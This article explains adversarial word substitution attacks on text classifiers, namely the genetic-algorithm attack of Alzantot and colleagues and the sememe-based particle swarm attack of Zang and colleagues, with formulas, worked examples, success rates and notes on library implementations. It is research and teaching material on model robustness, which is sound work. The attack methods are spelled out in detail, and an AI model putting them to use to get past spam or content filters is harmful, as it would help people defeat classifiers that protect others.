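# Genetic-algorithm and particle-swarm word substitution attacks on text classifiers

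## What is a word substitution attack, and why search with a population?

A word substitution attack changes the output of a text classifier by replacing some words of a text with near-synonyms. The classifier may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model and a text that fools it an adversarial example. The altered text should keep its meaning, so that a human reader would still give it the original label. Attempts to fool text classifiers are older than modern neural networks. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces them back to 2004, when spammers wrote emails to get past early filters.

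Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical example in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. A film review of about forty words begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their sentiment model labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They then changed five words: two uses of "terrible" became "horrific", the third became "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The model labelled the new version positive with 59.8% confidence, although it is, if anything, harsher.

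Finding those five replacements takes two steps. The attacker first lists substitutes for each word, from a thesaurus for instance, and then searches the combinations for one that changes the prediction. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) treat these steps separately in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* that any search method can work with any list of substitutes. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms are methods for the search step.

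### The formal problem and its size

Take a text x of W words. For the word xᵢ in position i, the attacker has a set Bᵢ of substitutes, which may be empty; Alzantot and colleagues, for example, never replace common articles and prepositions. The attacker builds an altered text x′ by choosing at most one substitute for each position. If f(x′) is the score that the attacker wants to raise, and m is the largest number of words that the attacker may change, the problem is:

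maximise f(x′), where each x′ᵢ is either xᵢ or a member of Bᵢ, and x′ᵢ differs from xᵢ in at most m positions.

In a targeted attack, f is the probability that the victim model gives to one particular wrong class. In an untargeted attack, f is one minus the probability of the correct class. For a model with two classes, these are equal. The attacker does not need to find the maximum of f and can stop at the first text the victim model gets wrong.

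In an example from Liu and colleagues, two words in the sentence "I love this movie" can be replaced. "Love" can become "like" or "favor", and "movie" can become "film" or "picture". Counting the original, each of these words has three options, which makes nine texts, eight of them new. If each of W words has T substitutes, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts, a formula that Yoo, Morris and colleagues give for synonym attacks in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020). The count does not depend on the language, and *Expanding Scope* (2023) applies the formula to attacks on Chinese text. A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes for each word has 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19, altered versions. An attacker who could test a thousand texts per second would need almost 400 million years to try them all.

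Even with a limit on changed words, a long text has too many possible versions to check one by one. If the attacker may change only 4 of the 20 words, about 20 million texts remain. In a 100-word review with the same number of substitutes per word and a limit of 20 changes, about 6 × 10^38 remain. Attackers usually add further constraints, such as a matching part of speech or a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences. The texts that satisfy all the constraints make up the search space.

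The search is difficult because substitutions interact. If each one added a fixed amount to the score whatever the other words were, the attacker could test every substitute once, which takes 160 trials in the 20-word sentence, and then combine the best ones, however many combinations there were. Liu and colleagues measured the interaction on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify IMDB film reviews. One substitution raised the probability of the wrong class by 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ on its own, and by 4.77 × 10⁻⁶ when "cinema" had already replaced another word. Both amounts are tiny because the model was almost certain of its answer, but the second is about 60% larger.

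Lei and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the input size. Their proof turns the subset sum problem (whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total) into an attack on a classifier, so a fast method for all attacks would also solve subset sum quickly. The result concerns worst cases and exact optima, so it does not rule out heuristics that often find a good enough text. All the attacks in this field are heuristics of that kind.

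### Why image methods do not carry over to words

Attacks on image classifiers mostly rely on the gradient, which measures how the model's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the model towards an error, and a human viewer doesn't notice. Alzantot and colleagues give two reasons why this fails for text. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't move "terrible" two per cent of the way towards "horrific". Readers can also see every change, so an attacker can't alter all the words slightly without being noticed.

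There is a partial way around the first obstacle. Neural text classifiers convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, and the output does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. An attacker can use it to estimate the effect of a substitution without running the model on the new text:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (v′ − v),

where v and v′ are the embeddings of the original and altered texts and ∇f(x) is the gradient at the original. Under this approximation each substitution contributes its own separate amount, and Lei and colleagues show that the attacker can then find the best combination in polynomial time. The trouble is that the approximation holds only close to v. The embeddings of two synonyms may lie quite far apart, and common network components such as ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, put kinks in the function. Lei and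 colleagues blame these problems for the weak results of purely gradient-based attacks. They still found the gradient useful for deciding which words to attack, after which they tested real substitutes in those positions.

Gradients also require access that an outside attacker rarely has. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output, and each altered text submitted counts as one query. A black-box attack is called score-based if the output includes the probability of each class, and hard-label if it includes only the predicted class.

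If a substitution lowers the probability of "negative" from 78% to 70%, a score-based attacker can see that the change helped and build on it. A hard-label attacker sees the label "negative" both before and after the change, and so learns almost nothing. Hard-label attackers therefore tend to work backwards. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), the search starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then restores original words for as long as the text keeps fooling it.

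### Searching with a population

A genetic algorithm keeps many candidate solutions at once, called the population, and improves them by a procedure modelled on natural selection. In a score-based text attack, the candidates are altered versions of the same text. The attacker creates the first population by making different small changes to the original. Each round, or generation, then goes as follows.

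1. The attacker submits every member of the population to the victim model and records its fitness, usually the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants.
2. If some member already changes the prediction, the search ends in success.
3. Otherwise the attacker draws pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter members. This is selection.
4. From each pair the attacker makes a child by taking each word from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
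5. The attacker changes a word in the child, which is mutation, and the children form the next generation.

Many versions, including the 2018 genetic attack, also copy the fittest member into the next generation unchanged, so the best score never falls. The search stops if it has not succeeded after a fixed number of generations.

Crossover suits word substitution because all members of the population line up word for word. From the parents "I like this movie" and "I love this film", it can produce "I like this film", which combines a change from each. The child may break a constraint on the whole sentence that both parents satisfied. Yoo and colleagues' implementation checks for this and retries the crossover up to 20 times before copying one parent instead.

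The usual comparisons are two simpler methods, greedy search and beam search. In greedy search, the attacker tries every allowed change of a single word, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats from there. Beam search works the same way but keeps the best b texts at each step instead of one.

Searching with a population may help because greedy search can get stuck. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland pictures the possible solutions as a landscape in which height represents quality. A single climber who only goes uphill may end on a minor peak, while a population samples many regions at once, and crossover can combine partial solutions from different regions. Holland expected this advantage in problems whose parts interact, as they do in word substitution.

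It is less clear how far the argument applies to text. Holland's version of crossover cuts two strings at one point and swaps the pieces, so symbols that sit close together usually stay together. Text attacks generally choose each of the child's words independently from one of the two parents. If two substitutions work only as a pair, and only one parent has them, the child inherits both just one time in four. Greedy search, meanwhile, has a guarantee for two simplified kinds of neural network. Lei and colleagues proved that the attack problem is submodular for these networks, meaning that each further change brings a diminishing return, so greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. That condition did not hold in the BERT measurement by Liu and colleagues, where the return grew. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which method is better on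 real models.

Both kinds of population search are much older than their use on text. Holland recounts that the first attempts to combine computing with evolution, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, worked poorly because they relied on mutation alone. Hans Bremermann at Berkeley then added a limited form of mating, and by the mid-1960s Holland had developed the genetic algorithm, which used both crossover and mutation.

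Particle swarm optimization dates from 1995 and began as a simulation of bird flocks. In *Particle Swarm Optimization*, Kennedy and Eberhart wanted to know how a flock finds food that no bird has seen before. Each simulated bird stored the best position it had visited and could also use the best position found by any member of the flock. Random pulls towards both positions brought the flock to a simulated cornfield within a few steps. The search ran slightly faster after they removed the rules that made the movement look like flocking. Their method moves points through continuous space, so using it to substitute words requires a different movement rule, which Zang and colleagues supplied.

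### Data, victim models and measures

Most experiments use a few public English datasets. Five of the six below contain single texts. The sixth, SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus), contains sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Typical length |
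|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | About 230 words |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | Positive, negative | Several sentences, much longer than MR |
| MR (Movie Reviews) | Short extracts from film reviews | Positive, negative | About a sentence |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 17 words |
| AG News | News items | Four topics | A headline and a sentence or two |
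| SNLI | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 8 or 9 words in the hypothesis |

On SNLI the attacker normally changes only the hypothesis. Alzantot and colleagues replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line", which changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction. Such short texts are harder to attack because the attacker can change fewer words. A 25% limit allows two changes in a nine-word hypothesis, while a 20% limit allows twenty in a 100-word review. Papers rarely use the long IMDB reviews in full. Alzantot and colleagues cut them to 100 words, and Zang and colleagues used only texts of 10 to 100 words.

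The victim models belong to three families. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word, updating an internal memory, and a BiLSTM does so in both directions. A word-level CNN (convolutional neural network) applies the same set of filters to each short run of neighbouring words. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates every word to every other. Google trained it on a large body of general text, and others then adapted it to particular tasks. These models do well on unaltered text. In experiments by Zang and colleagues, the BiLSTM correctly classified 89.1% of IMDB reviews, 83.8% of SST-2 sentences and 84.4% of SNLI pairs, and BERT scored about 90% on all three.

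The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attacker finds a version that the victim model misclassifies. Alzantot et al. and Zang et al. both attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successes. The modification rate is the share of words the attacker changed, and the query count is the average number of queries per text. Validity is the share of successful adversarial texts to which people still give the original label. Because this requires human judges, researchers measure it on small samples or not at all.

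Success rates from different papers are often not comparable. Yoo and colleagues stress that looser constraints allow more candidate texts, which raises the success rate whatever the search method. In their tests, the same greedy search against the same BERT model succeeded on 39.5% of Yelp reviews with one set of substitutes and constraints, and on 93.2% with another.

A low success rate is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because a heuristic search may have missed texts that would have fooled the model. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of test texts for which a mathematical proof shows that the model answers correctly under every allowed substitution.

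## How does the 2018 genetic attack work?

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues combines a routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text, with a genetic algorithm that calls Perturb repeatedly on a population of 60 altered texts. The attack is score-based, and the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, for instance "positive" for a negative review.

### Changing one word

Perturb starts from the original text or from a version that already has some changes, and takes four steps.

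1. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. A word's chance is proportional to its number of neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted embedding, where nearby words are mostly synonyms.
2. It lists the eight nearest neighbours of that word and drops any that lie more than 0.5 away.
3. It ranks the remaining candidates with a language model, which estimates how probable each one is in that context, and keeps the top four.
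4. It tries each of the four in the text, submits the results to the victim model, and inserts the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

Only the last step uses queries, at most four per call. But a full run makes more than a thousand calls, so it can need several thousand queries.

Perturb picks a word at random and then looks for the best available substitute, whereas mutation in a textbook genetic algorithm is entirely random. This search means Perturb can make progress even without the rest of the algorithm.

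The chance of picking a word is proportional to its number of neighbours, so a word with eight neighbours is picked four times as often as a word with two. It does not depend on how much the word matters to the victim model, so a word like "film" may be picked often although it carries almost no sentiment.

Alzantot and colleagues used a language model from Google's work on a one-billion-word collection of text to remove words that don't fit the sentence. The model ranks candidates but has no minimum score, so if only three survive the distance limit, all three go on to the victim model, however badly they read. It also measures how natural a word is, not whether the word keeps the meaning. In one published example, changing "signs" to "signals" in the hypothesis "Some people are holding up signs of protest in the street" changed the victim model's answer from entailment to contradiction.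 "Signals of protest" is passable English, but the people in the premise are carrying placards. The embedding has a single vector for each word, so it can't distinguish a sign that someone carries from a sign that something is about to happen.

### How counter-fitting separates synonyms from antonyms

Standard word vectors would be a poor source of substitutes because programs learn them from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly the same contexts. An attacker who relied on such vectors might swap one for the other, which would change the correct answer as well as the victim model's answer.

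Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They measured the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Starting from existing vectors, their method adjusts all of them to reduce the sum of three penalties:

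- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors are at right angles;
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way;
- for each pair of words that started out within 0.2 of each other, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance.

The third penalty preserves the information the vectors already captured. Without it, the method could pull a word towards its listed synonyms and away from related words that are missing from the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

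Their synonyms came from the Paraphrase Database, and their antonyms came from both that database and WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary database. The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, changed as follows.

| Word | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
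|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites are gone, but some of the remaining neighbours still can't replace the original word. "Afford" is a verb, and people don't write "a London film" to mean a British one. The language model is meant to filter out candidates like these.

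Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a stronger set of vectors. A typical human rater reached 0.78. They also looked at 17 pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in the Paragram vectors. Counter-fitting repaired eight, including "sunset" and "sunrise", and five of the eight were in neither list, so the corrections spread to other words. "Dinner" and "breakfast" were still too similar, as were "bride" and "groom".

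Errors of this kind appear in the adversarial texts. In another SNLI example from Alzantot and colleagues, "A girl wearing a dress looks off a cliff" became "A girl wearing a skirt looks off a ravine". The correct answer happens to stay the same, because the girl in the premise is wearing shorts and fishing at a pond. But a skirt is not a dress, and with another premise the same substitutions could have changed the answer.

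Alzantot and colleagues applied counter-fitting to GloVe vectors and measured the straight-line distance between them, because they saw no noticeable gain from using the angle instead. For vectors of length one, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, and a straight-line distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The attacker's vectors are separate from those inside the victim model, so the attack works the same way whatever embedding the victim uses.

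### The genetic loop

The search begins by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text, which produces 60 texts with at most one changed word each. Alzantot and colleagues describe these texts as distinct, but many must be duplicates when the original is short. Perturb picks a position at random, but its remaining steps are deterministic, so it always makes the same substitution at a given position in the original. A hypothesis with five eligible words can therefore yield at most five different texts, and at least 55 of the 60 are copies.

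Each round then follows the general scheme of a genetic algorithm. The fitness Fᵢ of a text is the probability that the victim model gives to the target class. The fittest text passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 children fill the other places. The algorithm draws both parents of each child from the current population, with probability

pᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₆₀).

Crossover gives the two parents an equal chance at every position, and Perturb supplies the mutation. The attack gives up after 20 generations.

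Crossover does not increase the number of changed words on average. Parents with four and six changes produce a child with about five, and Perturb then adds at most one more. Texts in the population therefore gain roughly one change per generation, or somewhat more if the texts with the most changes are also the fittest. After 20 generations, they have about 20 changes, the most that the experiments allowed in a 100-word review.

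Crossover can also undo a change, because a child may inherit the original word from the parent that kept it. Perturb has no step for restoring an original word. This may be one reason the full algorithm needed fewer changes than Perturb alone.

### One generation by hand

Suppose the attacker wants a sentiment model to label this sentence positive: "The plot is dull, the jokes are old, and the lead gives a terrible performance." To keep the arithmetic short, let the population have three members instead of 60. The probabilities and neighbours here are invented. Three calls to Perturb have produced these texts:

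| Text | Change from the original | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "terrible" → "horrific" | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | "dull" → "dreary" | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C | "jokes" → "gags" | 0.10 | 0.17 |

No text has reached 0.5, so the model still labels all three negative and the search continues. The fitness values add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Text A goes into the next generation unchanged, which leaves two places for children.

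For the first child, the algorithm happens to draw A and B. These differ in only two positions, so crossover has four equally likely results: both changes, "horrific" alone, "dreary" alone, or the original sentence. Suppose the child gets both changes and Perturb then picks the word "performance", which has six neighbours within the distance limit. Perturb drops "performing" and "efficiency", which the language model ranks last. It inserts "portrayal" because the victim model then gives the target class a probability of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for "showing", 0.44 for "rendition" and 0.41 for "display".

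The second child has A and C as parents. It takes "terrible" from C and "jokes" from A, which restores the original sentence. Perturb then replaces "old" with "ancient", and the resulting fitness is only 0.12.

The next round begins with fitness values of 0.30, 0.52 and 0.12. The model now labels the first child positive, and the attack returns it: "The plot is dreary, the jokes are old, and the lead gives a horrific portrayal." Three of the 15 words have changed, or exactly 20%.

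The algorithm may also draw the same text as both parents, in which case crossover has no effect. This happens 39% of the time with these three probabilities, but only about one time in 60 in a population of 60 different texts with similar fitness.

### The experiments

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two models, one for sentiment and one for SNLI. The sentiment model was an LSTM with 128 units that averaged its outputs over all the words of a review. It classified 90% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. The simpler SNLI model passed each word's vector through one layer, summed the results separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and fed the two sums through three more layers. Its accuracy was 83%. Because the sums ignore word order, this model treats "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" as the same sentence.

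The experiments used random samples of correctly classified texts from the test sets. On IMDB, the attack had to flip the predicted sentiment. On SNLI, it had to change the prediction from entailment to contradiction or the reverse, and a change to neutral did not count. An attack also failed if it changed more words than the limit allowed.

| | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked | 1,000 | 500 |
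| Limit on changed words | 20% | 25% |
| Attack success rate | 97% | 70% |
| Average share of words changed | 14.7% | 23% |
| Average time per success | 43.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

With samples of this size, the margin of error is about one percentage point for IMDB and four for SNLI. The times come from a single TitanX graphics card and cover only successful attacks. A failed attack runs for all 20 generations, so the average time over all texts would be higher.

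In a 100-word review, 14.7% is about 15 words. The population gains only about one change per generation, so most of these successes probably took several generations. In a nine-word hypothesis, 23% is about two words, the most the limit allows.

Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to its short hypotheses. The choice of target probably contributed too, because the attacker had to make the model predict a particular one of two wrong classes, while a sentiment model has only one wrong class.

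The two limits also make these very different search problems. With four substitutes for each of nine words and at most two changes, an SNLI hypothesis has about 612 altered versions (36 with one change and 576 with two), so an attacker could test them all. The 70% success rate therefore shows that many SNLI predictions change after one or two substitutions, but it is weak evidence for genetic search. Only the IMDB attack, with its far larger search space, seriously tests the search method.

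### What the comparison with Perturb isolates

To test whether the population helped, Alzantot and colleagues also attacked IMDB reviews by applying Perturb alone, repeatedly, to a single text. This succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words on average, compared with 97% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. The 45-percentage-point gap in success rate is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

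Both attacks used the same substitutes, language model, victim model and limit on changed words, so a generous synonym list or a weak victim model cannot explain why the genetic attack did better. Its advantage must come from what the genetic algorithm adds to Perturb.

But the algorithm adds several things at once. It keeps 60 texts instead of one, favours the fitter ones, and combines them by crossover. It also calls Perturb 59 times in each generation, while the baseline calls it once per step, and some of the gain may come from those extra attempts. If a single run of Perturb succeeded on a certain review one time in ten, at least one of 60 independent runs would succeed with a probability of 99.8%, without any selection or crossover. The published results don't show how often repeated runs would have worked on the reviews where the first one failed.

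Two further experiments would have settled much of this. The first would restart Perturb as many times as the genetic attack's query budget allows. The second would run the genetic algorithm without crossover, so that each child is a copy of one parent plus a change from Perturb. If this version performed as well as the full attack, crossover would be contributing nothing.

The baseline is also weaker than ordinary greedy search, although Alzantot and colleagues describe it as applying Perturb greedily. Greedy search compares substitutions at every position before it makes a change. Perturb picks one position at random and compares four words there, so the baseline can use much of its allowance on words that hardly affect the prediction. We can conclude from the 52% that a population beats this baseline, but not whether it beats ordinary greedy search.

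The limit on changed words seems to explain part of the gap. The baseline's successful attacks changed 19% of the words on average, and the maximum was 20%, so nearly all of them must have come close to the limit. Many of its failures may have been reviews that needed a few more changes. If so, the genetic attack's main advantage was finding smaller sets of substitutions that worked, and a looser limit would have narrowed the gap.

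Alzantot and colleagues give no baseline figures for SNLI, but they write that Perturb alone never succeeded within the limit. This is surprising because some of their SNLI examples contain a single substitution, such as "racer" for "runner". One call to Perturb could find such a text if it picked the right word, and this should have happened at least occasionally over hundreds of hypotheses. They don't explain the result.

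Alzantot et al. also tested whether people still gave the altered reviews their original labels, and whether training on adversarial examples made the sentiment model harder to fool.

### How other versions of the attack differ

Alzantot and colleagues released their code, and the attack is also available in TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks on language models. The library's version keeps the population of 60, the 20 generations, the eight neighbours and the four candidates, but differs in several other details, some of which could affect the results.

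The library's recipe is untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success. This makes no difference with two classes, but it makes SNLI easier to attack because a prediction of neutral is now enough. The library also makes the attack harder by limiting changes to 20% of the words on both tasks. It applies this limit whenever Perturb proposes a change, whereas the paper describes using it to decide which attacks failed. However, the recipe turns off the constraint check after crossover, so a child can inherit more changes than the limit allows.

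TextAttack's distance limit of 0.5 applies to the squared distance between two word vectors, because the library adds up the squared differences without taking the square root. The ordinary distance can therefore be as large as 0.71 rather than 0.5. For vectors of length one, this lowers the required cosine similarity from 0.875 to 0.75 and lets in less similar words. TextAttack also uses counter-fitted Paragram vectors instead of GloVe.

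TextAttack also chooses parents differently. It draws them with a softmax at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a text's chance proportional to e^(F/0.3) instead of F. In the worked example, the probabilities would be 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, a little more even than before. The effect is much larger when the victim model is confident and all the fitness values are tiny. If two texts have fitness 0.002 and 0.001, the paper's rule makes the first twice as likely to become a parent. Under the softmax, the first is only about a third of one per cent more likely, so selection is almost random until some text gets a substantially higher score.

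The paper describes the new word as one that raises the target score, but does not explain what Perturb should do if all the candidates lower it. In that case, TextAttack moves on to other words in the text until it finds an improvement or runs out, which can make a single call take much more computation. The paper also does not forbid changing the same word twice. Two changes of 0.5 each could move a word up to 1.0 away from the original, far enough to lose its meaning. TextAttack prevents this by setting a word's chance of selection to zero once it has changed.

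The language-model filter departs furthest from the description. In the code for TextAttack's *Google 1-Billion Words Language Model*, the model scores each candidate using only the word before it, which is a narrow reading of "context". The code also appears to contain a mistake. It ranks the candidates correctly and keeps the four best scores, but it doesn't keep track of which candidates they belong to and returns the first four candidates on the list. These are normally the four nearest neighbours, so the language model's ranking has no effect on which words go forward. The model still takes time to run, and the TextAttack developers warn that it is very slow and recommend a faster version of the attack.

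OpenAttack, another library, draws parents in proportion to fitness, as in the paper. If no substitute helps, it leaves the text unchanged. But its default population is 20, and it has no language-model filter or limit on changed words. It tests every substitute on its list for the chosen word, whereas the original tests four.

A success rate for "the genetic attack" therefore depends on which version the researchers ran. Without a limit on how many words can change, for example, OpenAttack can count a text as a success when the 2018 experiments would have counted it as a failure.

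## How does the sememe-based particle swarm attack work?

Zang and colleagues replaced both parts of the genetic attack, the list of substitutes and the search. Their attack takes substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes word meanings with small units called sememes, and searches with a particle swarm. Like the genetic attack, it is score-based and targets one particular wrong class.

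Before the particle swarm was introduced, *Open the Boxes of Words* (Zang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the same work, combined sememes with a genetic algorithm. On sentences from film reviews, this attack fooled an LSTM 76.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for WordNet synonyms and 57.0% for an embedding. The draft also changed the fitness function, dividing the gain in the target probability by the modification rate to favour texts that raise the probability a lot with few changes. Its results don't separate the effect of this change from that of the sememes. The final attack ranks texts by the target probability alone.

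### Choosing substitutes by sememe

The linguist Leonard Bloomfield described the sememe in 1926 as the smallest unit of meaning. HowNet, by Zhendong Dong and Qiang Dong, uses about 2,000 sememes to label more than 100,000 Chinese and English words. It labels each sense of a word separately, so "apple" has one set of sememes as a fruit and another as a computer brand.

An attacker may swap two words if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. Only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) are eligible. The attacker looks up the dictionary form of a word, then gives the substitute the ending that matches the original word's form. This changed "worst" to "seediest" in one IMDB review, but the step can go wrong, as when it changed "best" to "bestest" in another.

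The attack can swap two words if they have one matching sense, even if the text uses a different sense. In another published example, "full of dread" became "ample of dread". Both "full" and "ample" can describe a generous amount, but "full" doesn't have that sense before "of".

Words with the same sememes also aren't always synonyms, because 2,000 labels can't capture every difference among 100,000 words. For "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped", HowNet gives 64 substitutes, including popcorn, ham and chocolate, which are foods but not synonyms for "pie". WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The embedding gives tart, pizza, apple, cake and shoemaker, the last presumably because "cobbler" can mean either a shoemaker or a kind of pie.

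HowNet therefore gives the attacker much more to work with. Zang and colleagues counted the average number of substitutes per word:

| Source of substitutes | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

The average number of candidates in the first row is low partly because the genetic attack's language model keeps at most four.

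These differences grow quickly when the attacker combines substitutions. Suppose ten words of an SST-2 sentence have substitutes and the attacker may change up to four of them. Three substitutes per word give about 21,000 altered versions, and eleven give about 3.2 million.

The 2019 draft used a looser rule, which also treated two sememes as identical if one was a broader term for the other. In its Chinese experiments, this rule gave an average of 70 substitutes per word, compared with 6 from a thesaurus, but the success rate against an LSTM on restaurant reviews rose only from 86.5% to 93.1%.

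### A swarm that moves through sentences

In the original particle swarm, each particle has a position x, a velocity v and a record of the best position it has found so far, p. The whole swarm shares the best position that any particle has found, g. In each round, every coordinate d of the particle changes as follows:

v_d ← ωv_d + c₁r₁(p_d − x_d) + c₂r₂(g_d − x_d)

x_d ← x_d + v_d

The inertia weight ω sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pulls towards the two best positions, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers that vary the pulls from round to round. If a particle is at 2, its own best is 4 and the swarm's best is 7, both differences are positive, so the particle accelerates to the right.

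Words have no such directions. In 1997, Kennedy and Eberhart adapted the method to a simpler case, strings of zeros and ones. They kept the velocity as an ordinary number but used the sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to turn it into a probability, so that bit d becomes 1 with probability σ(v_d). The function is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive values.

Zang and colleagues extended this idea to words. A position is a whole text, and each coordinate is one word, either the original or one of its substitutes. Repeated changes therefore can't move a word further and further from the original, as they can in the 2018 attack. The score of a position is the probability that the victim model assigns to the target class.

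The attacker creates each of the 60 particles by changing one word of the original, and gives each of its words a random velocity between −1 and 1. Every round then has these steps:

1. The attacker scores all particles and updates each particle's own best text and the swarm's best text.
2. If the victim model assigns any particle to the target class, the search ends in success.
3. Otherwise each word gets a new velocity, v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]. The function I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ.
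4. With probability P_i, the particle moves towards its own best text. If it moves, it copies each word of that text with probability σ(v_d).
5. With probability P_g, it moves towards the swarm's best text in the same way, whether or not it moved in step 4.
6. With probability P_m, the particle mutates, which changes one more word.

Three of these quantities change with the round number t, out of a maximum of T = 20:

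ω = 0.2 + 0.6(T − t)/T

P_i = 0.8 − 0.6t/T

P_g = 0.2 + 0.6t/T

Particles therefore search mainly around their own best texts at first, then gather around the swarm's best text towards the end. The falling inertia weight supports this shift by making old velocities matter less in later rounds.

The mutation probability depends on how many words the particle has already changed. If E of its D words differ from the original, then

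P_m = max(0, 1 − kE/D),

with k = 2. A text in which half the words have changed no longer mutates. The genetic attack has no such brake and tries to change another word in every child.

Moving towards a best text is much like crossover, except that one of the two parents is always a best text and the chance of copying varies from word to word. A weak particle also stays in the swarm and can recover by moving back towards its own best text, whereas a weak text in a genetic population will probably leave no children.

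### One update with numbers

In this example, which uses invented texts, the attacker wants the victim model to label this 17-word sentence positive: "The plot is dull, the jokes are old, and the young lead gives a truly terrible performance." The current round is t = 5.

The inertia weight is 0.2 + 0.6 × 15/20 = 0.65. The particle moves towards its own best text with probability 0.8 − 0.6 × 5/20 = 0.65 and towards the swarm's best text with probability 0.35.

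The particle currently has "dreary" in place of "dull" and "ancient" in place of "old". Suppose each of the four words below had a velocity of 0.2 before the update. The old velocity then contributes 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, and each comparison adds or subtracts 0.35.

| Original word | Particle | Own best | Swarm's best | New velocity | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | dreary | dreary | dreary | 0.83 | 0.70 |
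| old | ancient | old | old | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| terrible | terrible | horrific | horrific | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| performance | performance | performance | portrayal | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Suppose the particle moves towards its own best text and copies "horrific" but not "old". It then skips the move towards the swarm's best text, as it does with 65% probability in this round. It now has three changed words: "dreary", "ancient" and "horrific".

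The mutation probability is 1 − 2 × 3/17, or about 0.65. If the particle mutates, "plot" might become "storyline", bringing the total to four changed words, or 23.5% of the text. This is within Zang and colleagues' 25% limit. The attacker then scores the new text, which becomes the particle's own best if it scores better than the old one.

### A doubtful sign in the velocity rule

The example shows a problem with the formula as printed. The particle has its lowest chance of copying, 0.36, for the two words where both best texts differ from it. Its highest chance, 0.70, is for "dreary", which it already has, so copying it changes nothing. A particle should be most likely to copy where it differs from the best texts.

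The trouble may come from adapting the rule for zeros and ones. In that rule, the difference p_d − x_d has a sign, so if the best string has a 1 where the particle has a 0, the velocity rises, and so does the chance that the bit becomes 1. With a list of possible words, the function I records only whether two words match. The velocity then has to represent how strongly the particle should copy, so a mismatch ought to raise it.

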